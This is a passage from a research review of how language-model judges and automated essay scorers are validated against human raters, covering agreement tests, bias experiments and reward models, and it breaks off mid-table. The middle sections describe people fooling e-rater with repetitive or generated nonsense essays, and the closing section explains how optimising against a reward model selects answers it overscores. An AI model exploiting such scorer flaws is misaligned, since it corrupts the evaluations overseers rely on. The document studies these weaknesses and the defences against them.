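and the p-value is 0.043. On its own, that would count as a win for the model at the usual 5% level. But the evaluator has run three tests, and more tests mean more chances of a false win. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all the wins and works even when the tests are related, as they are here because the same people appear in each. With three tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0091, the next below 0.0182 and the largest below 0.0273. The model therefore beats Cleo and Ben but not Ana. Its winning rate is two thirds, and it passes.

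This result depended on the allowance, ε. With ε at 0.05 or zero, the model would not have beaten any rater. Calderon and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own data, where nearly every model passed when ε was above 0.3 and failed when it was below 0.05. In their simulations, a model exactly as error-prone as the raters passed with fewer than 50 items when ε was 0.2, but didn't pass when ε was below 0.1. A pass therefore means that the model is probably not worse than a typical rater by more than ε, so readers need to know ε to interpret it.

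The suggested values are also debatable. The allowance is largest for experts, on the grounds that they cost more and are more reliable, which makes them harder to match. But people tend to hire experts for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, such as reading medical images, and that is a reason for a smaller allowance. Calderon and colleagues accept that the consequences of mistakes may justify a different value.

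### What the test found, and how it can mislead

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten data sets with six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on eight of the data sets. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised this to nine. The exception was MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations that experts compared in pairs.

Within a single data set, the result could depend on which feature the raters were judging. In images of skin lesions, all the models Calderon and colleagues tested passed the test for colour features, such as a bluish glow, but struggled with shape, such as whether the border was irregular. Testing only an overall score might have missed this difference. They recommend a separate test for each aspect.

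A poor judge can look good by usually giving the most common rating. In SummEval, the set of human-rated summaries that Chehbouni and colleagues criticised, the experts gave 89% of summaries the top mark for consistency with the source text. Mistral, a small open model, also gave the top mark most of the time, while the other models gave it to only about 30% of summaries. Mistral was the only model to pass on consistency. It also had the best average in step 3 across all four aspects, although its ratings correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. It rated much like the invented model that gave everyone a 4. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare labels, which would reduce the advantage of always choosing the common one.

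Weak raters make the test easier to pass. An evaluator who wants a favourable result could recruit careless raters, and the model might really outperform them. Calderon and colleagues concede that their procedure can't prevent this, so they want researchers to report how well the raters agreed with one another, to publish the ratings, and, when agreement is low, to use a smaller ε and more items.

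### Testing without a fixed panel

Large collections of ratings often come from hundreds of people who each rated a handful of items, and many don't record who gave which rating. The Alternative Annotator Test compares the model with individual raters, so it requires about 30 ratings from each identified person. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a version of the test without this requirement. Eleven of the 20 data sets they studied could not have met it.

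Omar and colleagues' AltRA-Test compares panels instead of individual people. The evaluator draws a random sample of items, the same size as the original set, with repeats allowed. For each sampled item, the evaluator picks three of its human ratings at random to form an all-human panel, then replaces one of the three with the model's rating to form a mixed panel. The evaluator then calculates agreement across all the items for each kind of panel. Omar and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two raters. The evaluator repeats this process several hundred times, and the model passes if agreement in the mixed panels is no worse than in the all-human panels, within a margin, in more than 95% of the repetitions.

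The margin is 10% of the human disagreement. If human panels agree at 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the evaluator needs good evidence that mixed panels agree at more than 0.56. If they agree at 0.90, the margin is 0.01. With this rule, the evaluator doesn't have to choose an allowance based on the type of rater, although 10% is still a choice.

Omar and colleagues based that figure on simulations in which they knew the correct labels. With 200 items, AltRA-Test passed 98% of the simulated models that made fewer errors than the simulated humans, and less than 5% of those that made more. With 100 items, it passed 88% of the better models. It also identified more of the better models than the Alternative Annotator Test did at the same rate of false passes, probably because it pools all the ratings instead of dividing them by rater.

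They then tested 18 language models on the 20 data sets, which included text, images, audio and video. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set, or 35%. When each model used whichever prompt worked best for it, models passed in 95, or 47%. The second figure somewhat overstates their performance, because a model with up to five prompts has up to five chances to pass, and the 5% limit on false passes applies to a single test, not to the best of several.

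The task mattered more than the choice of model. Every model passed the test when rating the sentiment of restaurant reviews, where adding the model typically raised the panel's agreement from 0.72 to nearly 0.79. No model passed on a data set about loneliness, where agreement was 0.90 among people and 0.61 in the best mixed panels. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 data sets, while the best open model, Gemma 3 12B, passed on eight of 17.

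Passing the test means little when people barely agree, because the margin grows as agreement falls. In the simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once human agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test unless agreement is at least 0.2, and several of their data sets on people's preferences between machine-made images, videos or voices fall below that level.

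### What a pass establishes

If a model passes either test, an evaluator could replace one member of this panel with it on similar items without making the ratings much less consistent. But passing doesn't show that the model's ratings are valid.

Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model under the Alternative Annotator Test always gives the majority label, or the average rating if the ratings are numerical. A model therefore gains nothing by being more accurate than the panel's consensus. The model of the 1917 corn experts would probably have passed, even though it predicted the yield poorly. Omar and colleagues likewise state that their test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the humans.

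The same feature counts against a model that is right where the panel is wrong. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cleo, the eight answers where the model contradicted all three counted against it, and would have done so even if all three people had misread them. Liu and colleagues may have found a real case of this, since their independent expert agreed with the models more often than with the people on English language arts. A failure therefore needs investigation before anyone concludes that the model is the worse rater.

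Agreement is a better guide when the raters are known to be accurate. One of the data sets that Omar and colleagues used contains small photographs of things such as animals and vehicles, each with a correct label, and the human raters were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the humans passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when the consensus is nearly always correct, but people who already have the correct labels seldom need a test for replacing raters.

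Whether a model passes also depends on which raters are in the pool. Omar and colleagues tested models on a data set about the safety of chatbot conversations, and four passed when the panels were drawn from all the raters. When they repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one of the four passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. A company that relied on the pooled result would not have known that those three models matched some of its users less well.

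A model that matches one rater can still be less accurate than a panel of raters. Suppose three teachers mark each essay, and a single teacher's marks have a reliability of 0.6. One teacher's marks then correlate with the true score at 0.77, while the average of all three correlates at 0.90. If a school replaced all three teachers with a model exactly as good as one of them, the correlation would fall from 0.90 to 0.77.

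Finally, the items in the test have to resemble the items the model will rate later. If a school tests a model on unaided student essays, the result may not hold for essays that students have polished with a chatbot.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

Most agreement studies record one label per rater, and many then combine those labels into a single correct answer for each item. For some items, a careful rater could defend more than one label. A sarcastic comment, for example, might be toxic or harmless depending on who reads it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy and finds that ignoring it can lead evaluators to choose the wrong judge.

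The problem arises when a rater who thinks that both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable has to pick one, because people may settle such cases differently from language models. Suppose that 60 out of 100 comments are clear and 40 are borderline. People consider both labels reasonable for the borderline comments, but most choose "not toxic" if they can give only one. Judge A labels all 60 clear comments correctly. It gives the borderline comments both labels when the instructions allow it, and "toxic" when they don't. Judge B labels only 50 of the clear comments correctly and always gives the borderline ones "not toxic" alone.

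| How the evaluator measures agreement | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| One label each, compared with the majority label | 60% | 90% |
| All reasonable labels, compared with the people's sets | 100% | 50% |

An evaluator using single labels would choose Judge B, which makes mistakes on clear comments and never identifies a borderline one. Judge A would be much better for a website that hides anything many readers could reasonably find toxic.

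Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on 11 real rating tasks. Judges selected with single labels performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with sets of reasonable labels, though the usual loss may be much smaller. An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes two practical uses in which the choice matters: filtering, where the judge decides which outputs to block, and estimating how common a property such as toxicity is.

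The earlier version also distinguishes three reasons why human labels vary: raters may interpret the item differently, lose concentration, or see two reasonable labels and have to pick one. Taking the majority label treats all three as noise. The simplest remedy is to let raters tick every label they consider reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, the evaluator can instead add "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are defensible. Either change makes the human standard more informative but doesn't remove shared bias.

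### Results for recent judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest recent study of agreement, with about 541,000 judgements from 21 language-model judges on three public sets of paired answers. In MT-Bench, people chose the chatbot answer they preferred or called it a tie. In JudgeBench, one answer is objectively correct. RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. The table gives results for five of the judges.

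| Judge | MT-Bench: exact match | MT-Bench: Cohen's kappa | JudgeBench: exact match | JudgeBench: Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 96% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 66% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0.45 | 67% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79% | 0.38 | 70% | 0.37 |

On MT-Bench, kappa was between 34 and 41 points below exact match for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute this to agreement by chance, which kappa removes and exact match doesn't. Chance can't explain most of the gap, however. With exact match p and chance agreement e, the correction lowers the figure by

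(1 − p) × e ÷ (1 − e)

They put chance agreement at about a third, because there are three possible verdicts. At that rate, correcting for chance should lower Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement by about 7.5 points, to a kappa of 0.77, but the reported kappa is 0.51.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties. The exact-match figure of 85% leaves out every pair that people called a tie, where the answers were hardest to separate, while kappa apparently includes those pairs. If so, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict as people on only about 67% of all the pairs. An agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing which items the evaluator dropped and whether the figure allows for chance.

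A judge's agreement on one set of items did not predict its agreement on another well. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Part of the reason is that the judges' kappas on MT-Bench were all within 0.14 of each other, so small differences could change the order. On JudgeBench they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. MT-Bench also measures preference, while JudgeBench measures correctness, and a judge can track preferences without being able to check whether an answer is correct. Norman and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in the models that have it, so some of these judges might do better in normal use.

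Consistency was also a poor guide to agreement. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of the judges tested repeatedly, with test–retest reliability of 0.99, but it had the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench, perhaps partly because it was sensitive to the order of the answers.

How closely models match human markers also depends on the task within a single university subject. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) used rank correlation to test whether five language models put work in the same order as human markers at Durham University.

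| Work to be marked | Number of items | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| University exam questions | 771 | Above 0.6 |
| School and textbook questions | 1,151 | Above 0.6 |
| Scientific plots made with code | 1,400 | Above 0.83 |
| Scripts of five short essays each | 55 | Near zero |

Yeadon and colleagues tried to improve the essay marks by showing the models examples of marked essays. This brought the models' average mark close to the human average, but the rank correlation stayed near zero, so the marks were no better at separating good essays from poor ones. An evaluator who looked only at the average error might have taken this for success. The researchers illustrate the problem with five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gave the same five marks in reverse order would have the right average and spread, but would rank the best essay last and the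 worst first.

The essay result is less precise than the others because, with 55 scripts, a correlation of zero has a margin of error of about 0.27 in either direction. Weak agreement therefore remains possible, and disagreement among the human markers may also have lowered the figure. Still, the contrast with the plots is far too large to be due to chance. The results for exam and textbook questions have a different limitation, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers. Real students make different mistakes, which may be easier or harder for the models to mark.

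Giving the models a worked solution improved their marking of structured questions. When Yeadon and colleagues supplied a false solution instead, the marks became less accurate, although the ranking was largely unaffected. The drop in accuracy suggests that the models were partly comparing answers with the solution rather than checking the physics. A department that used such a system would therefore need to make sure its solutions were correct, particularly if the marks counted towards a degree.

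### Severity and changes of version

Judges that rank essays about equally well can still give very different marks. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 12 language-model judges scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 essays in English. The researcher fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting any scores. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. Yet all the judges' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, so they would have looked nearly interchangeable from correlations alone.

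Human raters differ in severity too, but by much less. Two trained raters of the English essays differed by about 1% of the score range, while the harshest and most lenient of the 11 judges differed by 15% to 33%. The extremes of 11 judges will be further apart than two people, but on a measure that allows for this, the judges' severity still varied eight to 15 times as much as the trained raters'. The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from correction websites that don't say who the raters were, so it is hard to tell which judge was closest to the proper standard, but this doesn't affect the differences between the judges.

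Updating a model can also change its severity. The study compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity shifted in all five, by up to 133 points. A school that changed versions mid-year could have concluded that its students were getting much worse at writing. One model became unavailable during the study, so a school that depended on it would have had to switch.

Two of the preregistered predictions failed. One was that correcting for severity would reverse the ranking of some judges by weighted kappa, but the largest reversal was 0.029, and ruling out chance would have required 0.107. The other was that new versions would change in severity while their agreement with people stayed the same. In four of the five comparisons, agreement also changed, so a school that regularly measured agreement would have had some warning.

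Averaging several scores from the same judge for each essay made the scores more stable, but on three of the four sets of English essays the judges were still less accurate than a second trained rater. Adjusting each judge's scores to match a sample of human-marked essays helped more. It reduced the worst rate of wrongly failed students from 56% to 10%, and the false decline of 133 points to almost nothing. A sample of 30 to 100 essays was enough for most of this improvement. The adjustment couldn't correct a judge's disagreements with people about particular essays. Rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect a change of version in four of the five cases, but the smallest shift would have needed about 100.

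## Experiments on what rater models respond to

Adjusting a rater model's scores to match a sample of human-marked essays can correct its severity, but doesn't reveal which features of the essays produced the scores. Researchers can find this out by changing one feature of a text and having the model score both versions. The score should change if the feature is relevant to the construct and stay the same otherwise.

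Suppose two essay scorers each give the teacher's exact mark to 80 of 100 essays and miss by one point on the other 20. In this class, students who argue well also write more, so a scorer could reach this accuracy by responding to either the quality of the argument or the length of the essay. The experimenter picks essays that both scorers gave a 4 and writes two altered versions of each.

| Version of the essay | What the score should do | Scorer A | Scorer B |
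|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 4 | 4 |
| Extra paragraph that adds nothing | Stay the same or fall slightly | 5 | 4 |
| Same length, but the reasons no longer support the conclusion | Fall | 4 | 2 |

Scorer A responds to length and Scorer B to argument, although they agreed equally well with the teacher.

Each essay serves as its own control, so the samples can be fairly small. If the change in score has a standard deviation of half a point, 100 pairs are enough to estimate the average change to within about 0.1 of a point. The design requires no record of outcomes, but someone has to decide how each alteration should affect the score. For example, adding a redundant paragraph makes an essay slightly worse as well as longer, so it is worth having people rate some of the altered versions too.

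### Essays written to mislead a scorer

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited people to fool e-rater, the Educational Testing Service's essay-scoring program. Twenty-seven people, including students, linguistics professors and the company's own assessment specialists, wrote essays for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for admission to graduate school. They had a description of how e-rater worked, and tried to write some essays that it would score too high and others too low. Two trained readers, who didn't know what each writer intended, scored the same 63 essays from 1 to 6.

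The writers were much better at raising scores than lowering them. Powers and colleagues report that e-rater overrated 26 of the 30 essays that the writers expected it to overrate, eight of them by at least two points, but underrated only 10 of the 24 that the writers expected it to underrate. The largest gaps came from essays that repeated the same paragraphs. According to NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a statement against machine scoring from an American association of English teachers, the underrated essays included some with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions.

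On these essays, the two readers' scores correlated at 0.82 with each other but only at 0.42 and 0.37 with e-rater's. On ordinary GRE essays, e-rater appears to agree with a human reader about as well as a second reader does. Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010), in *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring*, found correlations of 0.76 to 0.80 between e-rater and a human rater, and of 0.74 and 0.79 between two humans. They used a later version of the program, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap between e-rater's correlations on the two sets of essays is very large.

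The 2001 study can't show how much each feature contributed, because the writers composed every essay from scratch. Isaac Bejar and colleagues ran a more controlled test in 2014, which Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) describe in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and the score stayed the same for 80% to 90% of the essays. Perelman (2020) objects in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words.

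In 2014, Perelman, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three students wrote a program that turns a few keywords into pages of fluent nonsense. All four scoring engines that they could access gave its essays high scores. On the testing service's practice site for the GRE, 38 of these essays all received at least 4 out of 6 from e-rater, and 16 of them received a 6. Perelman's *BABEL Generator* also records an essay that got 0 for being off topic, apparently not one of the 38, so the real success rate was slightly below 100%. The practice site had no human rater, so the experiment shows what e-rater rewarded, but not that a candidate could have earned those marks in the real exam.

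The developers responded to both experiments by adding detectors. After the 2001 study, they made e-rater flag repetitive essays and send them to human raters (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014, *Stumping e-rater*). Among essays that people had given a 0, a set of such detectors caught 96% on one type of question and 93% on the other (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012, *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*).

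In reply to Perelman, Cahill and colleagues generated 106,239 nonsense essays. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. The 2016 version, which included a new measure of coherence, scored many of them lower, though still much higher than they deserved. Cahill and colleagues then trained a program to recognise the nonsense from the same features that e-rater scores, and it made no errors on 41,260 test essays. E-rater adds up weighted features, so unusual vocabulary can raise a score even when it is far outside the range of real student writing. The program could detect the nonsense from the same features because it learned the limits of that range.

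The detector flagged 90 of 434,656 real exam essays, according to the paper's breakdown by task. The abstract gives 76, which is the figure for one of the five tasks. Human raters had given 89 of the flagged essays the lowest mark or judged them unscorable. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2023) later patented the method under the same title.

Perelman replies that the detector is unnecessary because no student can run his program during an exam. But students can still learn milder forms of the same habits, and there is some evidence that they do. The detector doesn't change how e-rater scores those. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, found that on one type of question, essays from mainland China averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters. The gap was much smaller for Taiwan, which shares the language. The researchers hypothesise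 that coaching schools on the mainland have students memorise correct but generic passages, which human raters mark down. However, when experts rescored some of the essays on which e-rater and people differed most, they concluded that e-rater overvalued length and was too lenient about language errors, which could produce such a gap without memorising.

### Telling a bias from noise

Unlike e-rater, a language-model judge may give two different verdicts on the same text. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that, when the models' output was set to be fairly random, repeating a judgement changed the verdict 13.6% of the time on average. So if an experimenter alters some texts and one verdict in seven changes, the alteration may have had no effect.

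Tests of presentation order can get round this problem by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. Suppose the judge prefers a different answer after the swap in 20 of 100 pairs. In each of those 20, it must have chosen the same position twice. If this were due to noise, it would choose the first and second positions about equally often, so if it chose the first position in 17 of the 20, it is almost certainly biased towards that position. Users can avoid position bias by having the judge score each answer separately, as DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) did in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*.

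Separate scores depend on how the scale is numbered, however. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on rating scales but kept the description of each level, so on a five-point scale, an answer that used to earn a 4 should now earn a 2. The researchers converted the new scores back and measured their agreement with the originals. As a baseline, they measured the agreement between the originals and a second run on the unchanged scale. Agreement after the reversal was no higher than the baseline in any of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and no judge was completely unaffected. The baseline ranged from 0.64 to 0.98, so without it, a judge whose scores vary between runs could have been mistaken for one strongly biased by the numbering.

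*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) varied the prompt and scale for ten reasoning models. When the models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, changing only the scale moved the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. When they classified answers as accurate or not, detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, although design choices rarely affected accuracy. Accuracy can stay the same if a stricter judge accepts fewer wrong answers but also rejects more right ones. Two studies that used different prompts could therefore report very different pass rates for the same chatbot.

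### The same labels shown to people and models

Few experiments give people and models the same manipulation, but *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) does. Haverals and Martin took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a rival version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which version better matched the intended style. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped.

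| Labels | People choosing the AI version | Models choosing the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Swapped minus correct | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

Both groups favoured whatever carried the human label, but the effect on the models was 2.5 times as large. Haverals and Martin suggest that models absorbed the bias from human culture during training, partly through the human preferences used to align them. This could explain the direction of the effect, but a faithful copy of these people would have shifted by about 14 points, and the models shifted by about 20 more.

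The human figure may be low because some participants hardly noticed the labels. If half of them ignored the labels, the other half must have shifted by about 27 points, which is much closer to the models' shift. Even so, replacing these participants with these models would more than double the influence of a label.

The original labels also contrasted a famous author with a computer program. The models showed a similar bias with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but Haverals and Martin didn't test these labels on people. In a second study, 14 models judged stories written by all 14, and the labels shifted their choices by 25.8 points.

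The evidence on length is harder to compare because the findings on human graders and models come from separate studies. *SoK: Grading Open-Text Legal Answers* (Nagl, 2026) reviews research in which human grades rise with length and language-model judges favour long answers. The models may have learned this preference from people, but the studies can't show whether the judges favour length more than people do. A longer legal answer may also cover more of the issues and so deserve some of the extra credit.

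If a model has copied a bias from human raters, a study of how often they agree won't detect it, but replacing the raters with the model leaves the people harmed by the bias no worse off than before. A bias that the model adds creates a new harm, though it shows up as disagreement with the raters. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes what look like examples of both kinds of bias.

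Sandra Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT and human raters judge attraction from transcripts of speed dates. ChatGPT's judgements and the humans' correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but only at about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both apparently treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these conversations. In another study, four language models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the 19 codes, the models' errors, judged against trained sociologists' coding, were related to who the interviewees were. On low educational ambition, the errors differed so much between refugees and hosts that they could have reversed the apparent relationship between refugee status and ambition. A model trained on the sociologists' codes had biased errors on only one code, so the difficulty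 of the task can't explain the bias. However, nobody varied the interviewees' identities experimentally, so the models may have been responding to ways of speaking that differ between the groups.

### Preference for their own output

DeShong and colleagues cite evidence that language-model judges can recognise their own text and tend to favour it. They may favour it even without recognising it, because a model that overlooks an error when writing a report will probably overlook it again when judging that report.

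The preference matters most when a judge compares a model's work with better work by people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A judge that preferred its own report to an employee's would therefore probably be choosing the worse one.

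A judge may score its own family's answers higher because they are better, so measuring favouritism requires a control. DeShong and colleagues compare each judge with one from an unrelated family. If a judge built on the Qwen model scores Qwen's answers 0.4 points above a rival's, and the unrelated judge scores them 0.3 points above, only the remaining 0.1 points suggests favouritism. They tested five judges on answers from two small models that coach dental hygiene students, and no judge met their criterion for favouring its own family. The study used 200 synthetic scenarios and no expert grades, so it could easily have missed a small preference.

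DeShong and colleagues also cite work that links the preference partly to how familiar a text is to the judge, not just to which model family wrote it. In Haverals and Martin's second study, models marked down stories with an AI label, whichever model had written them. A judge could therefore favour its own prose when it is unlabelled but penalise the same prose when it is labelled as AI-written.

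### Right answers through a correlate

Some experiments change something that should affect the results and find that it hardly does. Pita cites one in which Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the labels on the worked examples in a prompt with random ones. Performance fell by at most 5% across 12 set-ups, so the models evidently weren't learning the task from the examples. In another, Tom McCoy and colleagues tested whether early language models could tell when one sentence implies another. A sentence usually implies another that shares most of its words, so the researchers wrote cases where it doesn't. The models' accuracy on these fell below 10%, while guessing would have given 50% and expert annotators scored 97%. These models are old and the tasks are simple, but the results show how a model can get most ordinary cases right by relying on something that only correlates with the construct.

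Pita's own proposal, grain calibration, aims to detect this without any outcome. It starts from the conditions a theory sets for the construct. In moral psychology, for example, a text expresses "care" if it presents someone as suffering, treats the suffering as morally relevant, takes a stance on it, and is not really about something else, such as fairness. "My feet are killing me after that awful match" contains words associated with pain but meets only the first condition. A model that codes care by looking for such words would miscode this sentence, yet might agree well with human coders on most texts.

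The method works as follows:

1. Divide the construct into components small enough for the model to judge from the text.
2. Have the model judge each component separately and quote the passage that supports its answer.
3. Combine the answers by a rule fixed in advance, such as "care only if all four conditions hold".
4. Compare the results with those from a single overall prompt, and revise the wording to narrow the difference.

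When a code is wrong, the researcher can see which component failed, which is useful because errors can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When GPT-4 was asked about each moral foundation separately, it found only about 15% of the comments that human coders had marked as concerning authority, but when it was asked about all of them together, it applied the authority code far too often.

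A model might still judge a component by a shortcut, such as looking for the word "hurt" to decide whether someone is suffering. Nagl similarly notes that in legal grading, a quotation shows which passage the judge used but not that the passage meets the criterion. An experimenter could at least delete the passage and check that the answer changes. The method also needs a theory precise enough to supply the components. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026) discusses the method for a Portuguese model and says that it doesn't establish whether the codes predict anything or hold for other populations.

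### How much of a verdict the rubric explains

Feuer and colleagues proposed another test that needs no outcome in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025). A judge often scores an answer on several factors, such as accuracy and clarity, and then gives an overall verdict. Schematic adherence is the share of the variation in the verdicts that the factor scores can explain. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) sets out the calculation, which begins with a regression:

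verdict = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + bₖfₖ + error

Here the fs are the factor scores. A second regression adds their squares and products, in case the judge combines them in a more complicated way. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two regressions' R² values, the share of variation each accounts for. It ranged from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini.

This is essentially the square of the lens model's consistency term, with the judge's own factor scores as the cues. Goldberg's typical psychologist, with a consistency of 0.77, would have scored 0.59 on the same measure. A low value can mean that the judge relies on criteria outside the rubric, which is the 2026 paper's interpretation. Random changes in the verdict also lower it, and so would a sound judgement about something the rubric omits. Averaging repeated verdicts before fitting the regression would remove much of the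 randomness.

A high value is also ambiguous. If the judge forms one overall impression and fills in the factor scores to match, the factors will explain the verdict almost perfectly, even though the rubric had no influence on it. An experiment can distinguish these cases by adding factual errors to an answer without changing its prose. If the judge is using the rubric, the accuracy score and the verdict should fall while the clarity score stays the same.

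Schematic adherence also depends on the mix of answers in the sample, as does KR-20, the coefficient that Zhu tested. Zhu criticises Feuer and colleagues for reading a related statistic, Cronbach's alpha, as a sign of a judge's capability. For adherence, suppose the part of the verdict that the factors can't explain has a variance of 0.25. Adherence is 0.75 if the answers differ widely and the explained part has a variance of 0.75, but it falls to 0.50 for the same judge if the answers are similar and the explained part has a variance of only 0.25. Small samples can inflate adherence, because with five factors the second regression has 20 terms and can fit noise.

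### Flaws that nobody thought to test

These experiments can rule out only the flaws that someone thought to test for. When Cahill and colleagues generated their nonsense essays, e-rater already had flags for repetition, off-topic writing and unusual length, but those flags caught none of the 106,239 essays. Cahill and colleagues accept that developers will almost certainly not think of everything, and that they depend partly on the writing community to find weaknesses.

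Results for one scorer may not carry over to another. Cahill and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Derrick Higgins and Michael Heilman, who altered short answers in several ways and scored them with three programs. The changes affected some programs much more easily than others, and the programs' designs alone didn't show which would be most vulnerable. New kinds of writing can also expose new flaws. In *AI-generated Essays* (2024), Zhong, Hao and colleagues found limitations in e-rater's scoring of essays that language models had written or heavily influenced. Such essays hardly existed when e-rater's developers chose its features. The people who wrote essays to mislead e-rater in 2001 produced only 63, whereas training a chatbot against a reward model can search through far more answers for a flaw.

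## Experiments that optimise outputs for a reward model's score

Developers who optimise a chatbot's answers for a reward model's score are also testing the reward model on the answers most likely to expose its errors.

### Fitting and using a reward model

To turn raters' choices between pairs of answers into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use the standard version:

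P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for answer A. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average, over all the pairs, of

loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

A pair adds 0.13 to the total if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the other answer, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so the pairs that the model misranks by a wide margin influence the fitting most.

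The scores have no fixed zero. Adding five points to every answer to one question would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 3 on one question needn't mean the same as a 3 on another. The gap between two answers' scores also doesn't show whether raters all find the answers nearly equal or split into two groups that firmly disagree. If 60% of raters prefer A, the fitted gap is about 0.4 in both cases.

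The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n: a chatbot writes n answers to a question, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The chatbot itself doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, developers instead change the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the objective as

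average reward − λ × KL

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the drift. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ λ)

A two-point lead in score multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 7 when λ is 1 and by about 55 when λ is 0.5. Real training only approximates this solution.

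Best-of-n causes drift too, since it changes which answers users see. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a proof that this drift, measured as KL divergence, is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for the best of 16. Researchers can therefore compare best-of-n with training by how much drift each causes. Best-of-n has to generate n answers to every question, whereas training uses a large amount of compute once.

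### A good correlation that selects the bad answer

An agreement study weights each kind of answer by about how often the chatbot produces it, so a serious error by the reward model on a rare kind hardly affects the measured agreement. Optimising for the reward model's score makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common, including any that it scores too highly by mistake.

Gans illustrates this with a chatbot that has three possible answers to a question. An answer's quality is the probability that it is acceptable. Its reward is weighted 60% on quality and 40% on a spurious feature that raters happened to like.

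| Answer | How often the chatbot gives it | Quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
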